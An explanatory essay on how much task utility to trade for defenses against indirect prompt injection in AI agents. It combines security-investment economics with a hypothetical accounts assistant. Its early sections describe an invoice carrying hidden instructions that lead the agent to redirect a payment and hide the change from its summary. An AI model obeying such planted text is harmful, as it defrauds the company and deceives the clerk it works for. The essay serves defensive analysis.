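# How much task utility to give up for prompt injection defenses

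## Prompt injection and why defenses against it reduce what an agent can do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser, a database or a payment system. Most of the work people give agents involves reading what someone else wrote, which exposes them to indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a document, and an agent that reads them during an ordinary task follows the attacker instead of its user. (In direct injection, a separate problem, the user types the malicious text.) *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect attack and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. A hijacked chatbot produces bad text, but a hijacked agent can also alter company systems or move money. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers,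 lists injection among the main routes of attack in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

In a hypothetical example, an accounts assistant at a mid-sized wholesaler reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, looks up purchase orders and supplier records, and prepares payments in the company's banking software. A clerk gives it tasks such as "pay the bills that came in this week".

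The assistant works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into steps. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the clerk's request. It may fetch background documents and reason about what to do. It then writes a tool call, such as "open the newest unread email", and ordinary software executes it. The result, in this case the full text of the email, is added to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next step, and the loop repeats. The company trusts the developer and the clerk, but anyone who knows the mailbox's address can also put text into that context, and the company has no reason to trust all of them.

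Suppose one PDF invoice contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to send the payment to a different account and leave the change out of its summary. The clerk can't see the instructions, but the model receives them with the rest of the invoice and may prepare the payment to that account.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

SQL injection exploits the same kind of confusion. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless website runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark where outside input goes so that the database engine never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all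 the text so far, including both the clerk's request and the supplier's PDF.

Developers label which text in the context came from the user and which came from a tool, and they train the model to respect those labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations to detect which label a passage had carried. Since the wording was the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Yet on real conversations, they classified text that sounded like a user as user text, even when it had a tool label. The stronger this confusion was, the more often injections against an agent succeeded. A model can therefore give a line in an invoice some of a clerk's authority because it reads like a clerk's request.

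A mathematical version of the limit comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Imagine an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether the source was trusted or untrusted, the two being equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

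½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if trusted and untrusted text never produce overlapping representations and 0 if their distributions are identical. At a TV of 0.9 the observer still errs 5% of the time. For single words the overlap is certain, because "pay" enters the model as the same vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where context has altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume overlap and do not prove it. Their theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee and gives no rate at which real attacks succeed. And it leaves a way out: a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as a ceiling on payments, does not depend on the model's ability to tell who is speaking.

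### The families of defense

Deployers can choose among six broad kinds of defense and usually combine several. Each kind can stop the accounts assistant from doing something the clerk would have wanted.

Training the model is the least intrusive defense, since nothing else in the assistant's design has to change. Developers fine-tune the model to carry on with the user's task and ignore commands in retrieved text. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to recognise and ignore injections. But supplier emails, which are also untrusted text, contain many legitimate instructions, such as "Quote reference 4471 and send the remittance advice to our new credit controller." A model trained to ignore these pays the bill without the reference, and the supplier cannot match the money to the invoice. Training may also fail to stop unfamiliar attacks. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly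 memorise familiar ones without identifying where text came from.

Detectors and cleaners work on the text before the model acts on it. A classifier or another language model scores each incoming email and blocks the suspicious ones, or cuts out and rewrites suspicious passages. These defenses can interfere with legitimate email because ordinary business English can look like an attack. A supplier who writes "please ignore our previous invoice and pay the corrected one attached" is using nearly the same wording that filters look for, and if the filter blocks the email, the assistant is left with the wrong invoice to pay. Acting on smaller pieces of text would help, but only 6 of the 41 defenses of all kinds that Wang and colleagues surveyed act on individual passages or words. The others work on larger units, up to the whole context. David C warns in particular against lists of forbidden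 phrases, because attackers can keep rephrasing.

Isolation keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans and authorises actions. In a common form, a privileged model reads the clerk's request and calls the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the emails. The privileged model can pass the quarantined model's output along, for example into the body of a message, without seeing it. An injected command can no longer determine the assistant's next action, although it can still corrupt the text or figures that the quarantined model returns. Legitimate information in the emails can't determine the next action either. If the clerk writes "pay this week's bills, but hold any where the supplier says a credit note is coming", the privileged model can't tell which bills to hold because it never sees what the suppliers wrote.

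Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, judge that an email and calendar assistant's choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data, so isolation would leave most uses intact. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that general-purpose agents have to revise their plans all the time, sometimes only because a tool has returned an error. Accounts work falls between these cases. An agent has to change its plan for disputed invoices but not for routine ones, so how much utility isolation sacrifices depends heavily on how many invoices are routine.

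Schema restriction relaxes isolation by letting information from untrusted text through in a fixed form. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and options from a list written in advance by the designer. None of these can carry a sentence written by the attacker. The paper's scheduling agent, for instance, receives the other party's proposed meeting times as choices from a fixed set of slots, and the part that can read the user's calendar has no access to the email.

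An obvious schema for the accounts assistant contains an amount and an invoice number. If a supplier adds a note that it has changed banks, the schema has no field for this, so the note is lost and the assistant pays the old account. The designer could add a true-or-false field for "bank details changed", so that the assistant could at least stop and ask. A field for the new account number would restore the task completely, but it would also let an attacker supply an account number, which would serve the attacker as well as any command. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of false information from the threat they address. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* also recommends extracting only specific fields from outside text, but cautions that this greatly reduces the risk without removing it.

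Limits on tools and permissions restrict what a hijacked agent can do without changing how it reads content. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rule of thumb under which no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. The accounts assistant combines all three. Without outgoing email, it cannot answer a supplier who asks when payment will arrive. Rules about payees reduce its usefulness more. Xiang and colleagues discuss one, from an existing defense, that permits a transfer only if the recipient comes from the user's own request. If a clerk types "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com", the rule blocks the payment because the account details are on the bill and not in the request. The rule also doesn't check the amount, so an injection could still inflate a payment to a recipient the clerk named.

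With human approval, the assistant prepares each payment and the clerk confirms it. The assistant therefore can't complete payments unattended. If it is asked to pay overnight the invoices that qualify for an early-payment discount, it will miss any discount that lapses before the clerk logs on. Approval also protects less when the approver reads carelessly, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

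### Why some of the loss will remain

Better filters and richer schemas would recover some of these lost tasks. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that these improvements cannot recover all of them. One of their examples is an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real, and an agent that disregards every outside claim would disregard a real approval too.

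The proof compares two states of the world that the agent cannot tell apart. In the bank-change example, the supplier really has moved to a new bank in the first state, while a fraudster has sent the identical note in the second. The assistant has made every check it can and found no contradiction, so it has the same information in both states. Whatever its policy, it must therefore redirect the payment with the same probability, *p*, in both. It fails the honest supplier with probability 1 − *p* in the first state and pays the fraudster with probability *p* in the second, so a policy that lowers one of these probabilities raises the other by the same amount.

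A call to the telephone number already on file would distinguish the honest supplier from the fraudster, and so would a cryptographic signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and say their theorem does not establish that indistinguishable cases will always exist, because that depends on the checks available in each deployment. They expect such cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but their proof does not show this. One might also object that a forged note with no hidden command is ordinary invoice fraud, not prompt injection. They reply that many injections work the same way, by giving the agent a false account of who is asking or what the user has authorised. The classification matters less to a deployer than the fact that checks take time and money, and that where they are missing, extra security means fewer completed tasks.

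### The quantities and the choice

To compare defenses, a deployer has to put lost tasks and avoided losses on one scale. Five quantities are enough for a first comparison.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | For the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | Task utility | Share of legitimate tasks the agent completes correctly | Share of requested payments it prepares correctly |
| a | Attack success rate | Share of attacks in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants, for a stated number of attempts | Share of planted invoices that redirect a payment |
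| q | Exposure rate | Share of the agent's real tasks in which it meets an injection | Share of payment tasks in which an email or attachment contains one |
| V | Task value | What one correctly completed task is worth to the deployer, in money | The clerk's time saved on one bill |
| L | Loss per successful attack | Cost to the deployer, in money, when one injection succeeds | The misdirected payment and the cost of cleaning up |

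Tests supply U and a. The usual definitions come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite that places agents in simulated workplaces with email, banking and travel bookings. *AgentDojo* calls U "benign utility" when no attack is present. It separately counts the tasks an agent completes correctly under attack, because an injection can wreck a task without achieving the attacker's goal. In some of its tests, the attacker wins a case if any one of several attacks works. This can only raise a, so a figure for a means little without the number of attempts. No test suite can supply q, V or L, because they depend on who writes to the company, what its clerks cost and how much money the assistant can move.

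The chance that an average task includes a successful injection is q × a, and the expected value of giving that task to the agent is

U × V − q × a × L

less the cost of running the model and its defenses. A configuration is one particular combination of model, filters, isolation, permissions and approvals, and each has its own U and a. Some defenses work on the other terms. A ceiling on payments leaves a where it was and lowers L, while a mailbox that accepts only known suppliers lowers q, at the price of every first invoice from a new one.

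The deployer should include one configuration with no agent at all. The clerk then keeps paying bills by hand, so U, a and the expected value are all zero. David C treats this as a serious option, writing that a language model may not suit the job if the system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation. An undefended assistant can have a negative expected value because of fraud, as can a heavily defended one that completes too few payments to cover its running costs.

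## Economic theory of how much security to buy

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the standard model of how much money a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer database or its accounts. A company that defends an AI agent gives up some completed tasks as well as money, so the model needs some changes before it applies. The company still compares what it gives up for a further unit of protection with the expected loss that unit removes.

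### The Gordon-Loeb model

The firm faces an attack with probability p. An attack succeeds against the firm's existing defenses with probability v, called the vulnerability, and a successful attack causes a loss L. If the firm adds no further defenses, its expected loss is p × v × L.

If the firm then spends an additional amount z, the breach function S(z, v) gives the probability that an attack succeeds. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions that Gordon and Loeb place on this function. Information that is already invulnerable stays invulnerable, and spending nothing leaves the breach probability at v. Each further dollar lowers the breach probability, but by less than the dollar before it.

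The expected net benefit of spending z is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent:

(v − S(z, v)) × p × L − z

The firm should keep spending as long as another dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. At the best level of spending, z*, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. This is the first-order condition:

−S_z(z*, v) × p × L = 1

where S_z is the slope of the breach function, the change in breach probability per extra dollar.

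Suppose an attack is certain (p = 1), a breach costs $1,000,000, and v is 0.2, so that the expected loss is $200,000. Suppose also that spending works according to

S = v / (0.00002z + 1)

The first-order condition then becomes 4 / (0.00002z + 1)² = 1, where the 4 is 0.00002 × $200,000. The term in brackets must equal 2, which gives z* = $50,000. Spending this amount halves the breach probability to 0.1 and the expected loss to $100,000. The firm's total cost, including the security spending, is $150,000, compared with $200,000 if it does nothing. If it spent $100,000, the breach probability would fall to 0.067, but the total cost would rise to about $167,000. If the initial expected loss had been $50,000 or less, even the first dollar of spending would have saved no more than a dollar, so the firm should have spent nothing.

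Gordon and Loeb studied two classes of breach function:

- Class I: S = v / (az + 1)^b
- Class II: S = v^(az + 1)

The constants a and b describe how productive the spending is. The worked example belongs to class I, with a = 0.00002 and b = 1.

Class II behaves differently when v is very high. With the same a and the same $1,000,000 loss, a firm with v = 0.2 should spend about $58,000. At v = 0.01 the first dollar saves only 92 cents, because there is little risk to remove. At v = 0.99 it saves only 20 cents, because spending hardly reduces the risk. The firm should spend nothing in either case. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a firm should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information. For an agent, the equivalent of v = 0.99 is a model that follows almost any injection. The company may do better to remove the agent's payment tool than to buy another filter.

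Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both classes, the best level of spending is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. In the worked example, that ceiling is about $73,600 and the best level is $50,000, or 25% of the expected loss.

### When the 37% ceiling holds

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applies to every breach function that meets their conditions. In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge (2012) proved that it applies to any log-convex function, including those in both of Gordon and Loeb's classes. Under ordinary diminishing returns, each dollar removes fewer percentage points of breach probability than the one before. Log-convexity also requires that each dollar remove no larger a *proportion* of the remaining probability than the one before.

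To prove the 1/e bound, let z* be the best level of spending and R the expected loss that remains at that level. The last dollar spent reduces expected loss by one dollar, which is a proportion 1/R of what remains. By log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion. Working backwards from R, the original expected loss was therefore at least R × e^(z*/R). Spending as a share of the original expected loss is then at most x × e^(−x), where x = z*/R. This is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1/e.

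Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity in practice. If protections work independently, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of the chances of getting past each one. For a firm that buys the most cost-effective protections first, this product is a log-convex function of spending, assuming the firm can buy fractions of a protection. Both assumptions, independence and fractional purchases, are doubtful for injection defenses. Two filters trained on the same attacks will tend to miss the same new ones, and a firm can't buy a fraction of an isolation design.

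Without log-convexity the ceiling can fail. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), built his counterexamples from threats that a firm can remove completely if it spends enough:

S = v × (1 − z/b)^k for spending below b, and zero from there on

Here b is the price of complete security. With the same expected loss of $200,000, b = $200,000 and k = 2, the first-order condition gives z* = $100,000, which is 50% of the expected loss. The best level is this high because each dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining expected loss as spending approaches b. Gordon and Loeb's conditions require k to be slightly above 2 and the function never to reach zero, but Willemson shows that the best level can still be arbitrarily close to 50%. If the function's second derivative is allowed to be discontinuous, k can approach 1 and the best level approaches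 100%. Hausken had earlier found counterexamples that depart further from the original conditions, such as functions in which the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more.

Gordon and Loeb, writing with Lei Zhou in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), accept that the 37% rule does not always hold when Lelarge's assumptions fail. The three published another paper, *Cybersecurity Budgeting*, in 2026. They still recommend 37% as a general upper limit, according to *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), from the University of Maryland Robert H. Smith School of Business. They also say firms find it hard to measure the productivity of security spending. This matters because the ceiling depends entirely on the shape of the breach function, which describes how productive that spending is.

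There is little evidence on the shape of real breach functions. Tanaka and Matsuura examined viruses spread by email and found that class II fitted better than class I. Willemson points out in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that they compared only those two classes, and that other functions could produce the same pattern. A deployer without a measured curve for injection defenses therefore has no good reason to treat 37% as a limit.

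### From money spent to tasks lost

The model also assumes that a firm can buy protection without disturbing the rest of its business. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, observes that Gordon and Loeb obtained their insights by considering information apart from the firm's other economic activity. This works well for a firewall that staff never notice, but badly for a schema that drops a supplier's note about a credit, because the main drawback of that defense is the damage it does to the firm's other activity.

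To include that damage, compare two configurations of the same agent. The looser one has a task utility of U₀ and an attack success rate of a₀. The stricter one has lower values of both, U₁ and a₁. Running them costs c₀ and c₁ per task. With the task value V, the exposure rate q and the loss per successful attack L as before, the two expected values per task are

U₀ × V − q × a₀ × L − c₀

U₁ × V − q × a₁ × L − c₁

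Subtracting one from the other shows that the stricter configuration pays when

V × (U₀ − U₁) + (c₁ − c₀) < q × (a₀ − a₁) × L

The left side is the value of the tasks lost plus any added running cost, and it replaces z in the Gordon-Loeb model. The right side is the expected loss avoided, with q replacing p, a₀ replacing v, and a₁ replacing S.

If the running costs are equal, dividing both sides by V and by q × (a₀ − a₁) gives the condition

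L / V > (U₀ − U₁) / (q × (a₀ − a₁))

The right side is the break-even loss ratio. The stricter configuration is worth having only if the loss from one attack is at least this many times the value of one task. If the stricter configuration also costs more to run, the ratio rises, because (c₁ − c₀) / V is added to the utility lost in the numerator.

The ratio separates what tests can measure from what a deployer has to judge. The deployer can judge whether its own L/V is plausibly above or below the ratio without settling on exact values for L or V. The deployer must still estimate q, and the result is very sensitive to that estimate.

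For example, suppose isolation lowers the accounts assistant's utility from 90% to 80% and its attack success rate from 30% to 5%, and that one task in 1,000 contains an injection. The break-even ratio is 0.10 / (0.001 × 0.25) = 400. If preparing a payment correctly is worth $5, isolation is worthwhile if a successful attack costs more than $2,000. If isolation also adds five cents per task in running costs, the threshold rises to $2,200. If only one task in 100,000 contains an injection, the ratio is 40,000 and the threshold, without running costs, is $200,000.

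A stricter configuration can pass this test and still lose money. With one injection in 1,000 tasks and a loss of $100,000 per successful attack, the isolated assistant is far better than the open one, but it still loses $1 per task on average because it completes $4 of work and incurs $5 of expected fraud. With these numbers, the open assistant is best when L is below $2,000, and the isolated one is best between $2,000 and $80,000. Above $80,000, the company should use no assistant and let the clerk prepare the payments.

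The formula makes two simplifications that affect the answer. It values every failed task at zero, although a payment the assistant gets wrong without anyone noticing costs more than one it hands back unfinished. It also assumes that q stays the same whichever configuration the company chooses, which may not be true if attackers adapt.

### Volume, discrete steps and the arrival of attacks

In the original model the firm spends z once, but the tasks lost to a defense add up for as long as the agent runs, so running more tasks doesn't reduce the average loss per task. If injections make up a constant share of tasks, the number of tasks cancels out, and the break-even ratio is the same for a company that pays 500 bills a year as for one that pays 500,000. Only one-off costs favor the larger company. A $20,000 engineering project adds $20 per task if the company runs 1,000 tasks, but only 20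 cents if it runs 100,000.

But the share need not be constant. Suppose fraudsters send the wholesaler 50 poisoned invoices a year, however many genuine invoices it receives. If the number of genuine invoices doubles, q falls by roughly half. The defense then blocks twice as many legitimate payments to stop the same 50 attacks, so the break-even ratio roughly doubles. A deployer should therefore find out whether the number of attacks grows with its workload.

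Defenses also come in discrete steps. A company can isolate the mailbox or leave it open, so it can't apply the first-order condition to the last dollar spent. It can instead compare each step with the one before. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou do this in their 2016 paper for an invented manufacturer that buys security in units of $1 million. One of its databases would cost $100 million to lose and has a 20% chance of a breach, for an expected loss of $20 million. Spending z million dollars divides the expected loss by 1 + z. The first million saves $10 million, the second $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth exactly the $1 million it costs, so the firm stops at four. If the firm looked only at total savings, it might buy a fifth unit, because spending $5 million saves $16.7 million altogether, even though the fifth million saves only about $0.7 million.

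The 37% ceiling no longer applies when steps are large. In the invented example above, suppose a successful attack costs $2,100, so the open assistant's expected loss is 63 cents per task. Isolation removes 52.5 cents of that loss and costs 50 cents in lost work, or 79% of the expected loss. It is still worth having if the company has no intermediate option. In every case, a defense should not cost more than the loss it removes.

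Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period with a fixed probability of attack, but attacks often come in bursts after someone discovers a new vulnerability. Callegaro and colleagues extend the model to cover these bursts by having each attack temporarily raise the rate at which further attacks arrive. In one of their simulations, the baseline rate is 27 attacks per unit of time, and each attack adds 9 to the rate, an increase that fades quickly. Their formula gives a long-run average of 67.5, two and a half times the baseline, so a firm that measured its exposure during a quiet spell would badly underestimate it.

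Callegaro and colleagues find that a firm which adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does considerably better than one that fixes its budget in advance. Because they lack public data, they assume that losses are no larger during a burst of attacks than at other times. Adjusting should be easier for an agent than for most systems, because a company can switch many of the agent's restrictions on and off. If q rises tenfold for a week after criminals begin to share a new injection, the break-even ratio in the example falls from 400 to 40. If the wholesaler noticed the burst in time, it could isolate the mailbox for that week and then go back to normal, losing only a week's worth of tasks. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's 2026 paper proposes a simpler version of the same idea, which keeps the static model but updates the probability of attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of spending whenever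 new information arrives.

### Attackers who respond to the defense

All of these versions assume that attackers don't adapt to the defense. In *Risk Matters* (2025), Gordon writes that AI has made the interaction between attackers and defenders more automated and adaptive, and that defenders have no dominant strategy, meaning no choice that is best whatever the attacker does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker who decides how hard to try after seeing how good the defense is.

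In this economic model, the attacker can make any number of attempts, y. Each costs c and succeeds with probability s, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^y. The attacker gains G from a success and chooses y to maximise the expected gain minus the cost of the attempts. The defender knows this and chooses beforehand how far to reduce s.

Moderate hardening can lead such an attacker to make more attempts. When s is high, one or two attempts are enough. As s falls, the attacker at first compensates with more attempts, then makes fewer. Once s is below 1 − e^(−c/G), the attacker gives up because even a single attempt isn't worth its cost. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that threshold the price of deterrence.

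In one of their examples, the defender's loss and the attacker's gain are both $100,000, each attempt costs $10,000, and the breach function is class II with a = 0.0001. The attacker is deterred once the probability of success per attempt falls to about 9.5%. For a system with an initial vulnerability of 0.79, their formulas give the following results, to the nearest $100.

| Defender's choice | Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Total cost |
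|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | $0 | 94% | $93,600 | $93,600 |
| Spend the Gordon-Loeb optimum | $26,400 | 82% | $81,900 | $108,300 |
| Pay the price of deterrence | $89,800 | 0% | $0 | $89,800 |

Of the three spending levels, the one that is best against a single attack is the worst against an attacker who responds. It lowers s from 0.79 to 0.42, but the attacker offsets much of this by making more attempts. The defender does best by spending about 90% of the potential loss. If the initial vulnerability is slightly higher, at about 0.80, deterrence becomes too expensive and the best amount to spend drops to zero.

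Ebel and Mitra conclude that a rational defender may invest up to the expected loss from doing nothing, which a persistent attacker can bring arbitrarily close to the whole potential loss. Their breach functions are log-convex, so the 37% ceiling fails here only because the attacker responds.

How far this carries over to injection depends on the attacker. Ebel and Mitra assume an attacker who knows the target's success rate and pays $10,000 per attempt. An injection can cost as little as sending an email. If each attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $10,000, deterrence requires a success rate below about one in 10,000, which would be hard for a filter to achieve. A payment ceiling may be a cheaper deterrent because it lowers G. If the ceiling is $100 and the attacker can't collect repeatedly, the success rate has to be below about one in 100. Someone who plants the same injection on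 thousands of web pages will not try harder just because one company has isolated its agent, so a fixed q is a reasonable assumption for untargeted attacks. It is much less reasonable for a fraudster who has picked out the wholesaler and can keep sending invoices until one works.

### When a defense costs more than the attack

Attackers who respond to defenses are a reason to spend more on security than the basic model suggests, but the effort security requires of people is a reason to spend less. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that computer users who ignore security advice are right to do so, because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm the attacks cause them.

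His clearest example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent 10 hours recovering. Averaged over all users, that is 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or 2.22 minutes a year. Checking addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. Even if the advice eliminated phishing, it would be worthwhile only if following it took less than 0.36 seconds a day.

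Herley also made the comparison in dollars, valuing the time of 180 million American adults online at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. At that rate, a minute a day from each of them costs $15.9 billion a year. He put the victims' clean-up time at $96 million and direct losses from phishing at $60 million, or 33 cents per user. Banks generally covered the direct losses.

Herley assumed the minute a day rather than measuring it, and the phishing rate is an estimate from the late 2000s, but the gap is so wide that neither matters much to the conclusion. Checking for only five seconds a day would still take about 14 times as much time as it could save. His general test is that a precaution must cost less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim. The test for a stricter agent is the same, with q × (a₀ − a₁) in place of Δp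 and L in place of H.

Human approval is the defense most like Herley's example. Suppose a clerk who costs the company $30 an hour needs 20 seconds to check each payment. Each approval then costs about 17 cents, even when nothing is wrong. If approval lowers the attack success rate by 25 percentage points and one task in 1,000 contains an injection, it saves money when a successful attack costs more than about $670. At one task in 100,000, the threshold is about $67,000, so approval could be justified for an account with a large balance but not for an expenses account with a low limit.

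Two features of agents weaken the analogy. Phishing victims in Herley's calculation lost about a working day, but an agent that can make payments may lose a very large sum at once, and an average from past years can miss such a loss. Herley's users could also ignore the advice, which kept its real cost far below $15.9 billion. A clerk can click through an approval without reading it, but can't ignore a schema that has discarded part of an email, so the company bears the full loss on every task the schema spoils.

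Herley also explains that such costs go unnoticed because the people who write security advice treat users' time as free and plan for the worst case, which for phishing was about 270 times the average harm. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's 2026 paper identifies a related problem inside firms, where the finance chief often controls the budget but the security or information chief is responsible for the result. Payments that an agent fails to prepare may appear in neither chief's accounts. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou also stress the opposite error, that firms underinvest when they ignore the costs a breach imposes on others. If a hijacked assistant sends malicious emails to the wholesaler's suppliers, much of the damage falls outside the wholesaler's own L.

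One of Herley's remedies is to aim precautions at the people most at risk. To apply this to the earlier example, suppose the 10% of the accounts assistant's tasks that involve new suppliers contain 90% of the injections. For these tasks, q is 0.009 and isolation has a break-even ratio of 44, compared with 3,600 for the other tasks. With tasks worth $5, the wholesaler should isolate emails from new suppliers if a successful attack costs more than about $220, but emails from established suppliers only if it costs more than $18,000.

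## Economic models written for AI agents

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm already has its database and decides only how much to spend on protecting it. A company that uses AI agents also decides how much work to give them, which affects both how easily attackers can get in and how much damage they can do. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models the spending and the delegation decisions together.

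### How widely to deploy

Choi's firm chooses α, the extent of its AI deployment, and d, its spending on defense. It takes three other quantities as given:

- θ, the capability of the AI system
- μ, organisational readiness, or how well the firm's processes and staff are prepared to make use of AI
- λ, loss severity, which is lower if the firm's access controls and separation of systems keep a breach from spreading

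All five are index numbers, not dollars or percentages. None of them is the same as U, a, q, V or L, and in particular α has nothing to do with the attack success rate a. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ) × α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λ × α × θ − d

The first term is the value of the AI's work, and the second is the cost of coordinating it, which grows faster than deployment. The third is the expected loss from breaches, which is the probability of a breach, α / (α + d), times the damage a breach does, λαθ. The last is defense spending.

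The damage depends on capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more data and authority. An assistant that only copies figures from invoices needs to read one mailbox, while one that settles supplier disputes is worth more but may also need to amend supplier records and issue refunds. Anyone who hijacks the second assistant gets those permissions too. Choi limits this assumption to firms whose access controls have fallen behind their AI systems.

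For any level of deployment, the firm should add defense until the last unit spent reduces the expected loss by one unit. This gives

d = α × (√(λθ) − 1)

as long as λθ is above 1. Below that, defense isn't worth buying. At this level of defense the breach probability is 1/√(λθ), and substituting both results into the profit function leaves

(θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)) × α − α²/2

which is highest when α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

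For a firm with a loss severity of 4 and an organisational readiness of 5, the formulas give these results:

| Capability (θ) | Best deployment if there were no cyber risk | Best deployment (α) | Defense spending (d) | Breach probability | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 2 |
| 9 | 14 | 3 | 15 | 17% | 4.5 |

Choi calls the fall from 3 to 2 the deployment paradox, because a better AI system leads the firm to use less AI. When capability rises from 1 to 4, each unit of deployment produces 3 more units of value, but the security burden on each unit (defense spending plus remaining losses) rises by 4. When capability rises from 4 to 9, the burden rises by 4 again but the value rises by 5, so deployment recovers. Deployment is lowest where θ equals λ. If λ is 1 or less, deployment never falls as capability improves.

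Profit follows the same pattern. The firm with a capability of 1 would turn down a free upgrade to 4 and be indifferent to a free upgrade to 9. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap, in which a firm sensibly keeps an older system because its controls cannot contain a better one.

### What happens when permissions stop growing

The paradox depends on the assumption that permissions grow with capability. In an appendix, Choi replaces θ in the damage term with θ^γ, where γ measures how strongly permissions respond to capability. The table uses γ = 1. If γ is 0, a more capable system gets no additional authority, and the same firm's best deployment rises from 3 to 6 to 11 across the three capability levels. It also rises, from 3 to 4.3 to 8.1, if γ is ½ and permissions grow more slowly than capability.

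This is an argument for least privilege, the rule that a system should hold only the permissions its task requires. If the wholesaler upgrades the model in its accounts assistant but doesn't change the assistant's permissions, a hijacker gains no new permissions. Isolation can also weaken the link. The quarantined model that reads supplier emails has no tools, so giving the planning model more authority does not directly give that authority to whoever writes the emails. More monitoring raises d but does not weaken the link. Choi therefore prefers rules on permissions and containment to rules that make firms spend more on security.

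The profit function leaves out the value lost by restricting the agent. The value of the AI's work stays at θα however few permissions the agent has, although Choi's premise is that the most valuable uses need broad permissions. Suppose instead that tight permissions hold the damage constant but make the value of capability grow only with its square root. The best deployment levels are then 3, 4 and 5. These are still better than the unrestricted firm's 3, 2 and 3, but the increase is only a quarter of what Choi's formula gives when restricting permissions doesn't reduce the value of the work.

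Reorganising permissions is also expensive. Choi shows that if this cost rises steeply, a firm may rationally leave part of the problem unsolved, which the paper calls rational security debt.

Checking permissions one at a time may not be enough either. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose one of the wholesaler's agents can edit supplier records and another can pay whatever account is on record. Neither can redirect a payment alone, but an attacker who influences the first can change the account that the second pays. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes pricing such combinations. An agent holds a small set of permissions by default and temporarily borrows more when a task needs them, within limits set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget, the price rises with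 the combined power of the permissions held, and forbidden combinations have an infinite price. A scheme like this could let the assistant amend a supplier record when necessary without giving it permanent permission to do so.

There is little evidence on whether permissions grow with capability. Choi cites a survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but this shows only that permissions are broad. No existing dataset records how they change as models improve, and the paper's comparison of industries does not supply this evidence. It sets λ to 1 for the average cost of a data breach, $4.88 million, and scales λ for each industry accordingly, giving 1.14 for industrial firms and 1.25 for financial firms. With these values, an industrial firm accepts a particular upgrade and a financial firm refuses it. But Choi acknowledges that setting the average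 to 1 is arbitrary. If it were 0.5, every industry in the comparison would accept the upgrade.

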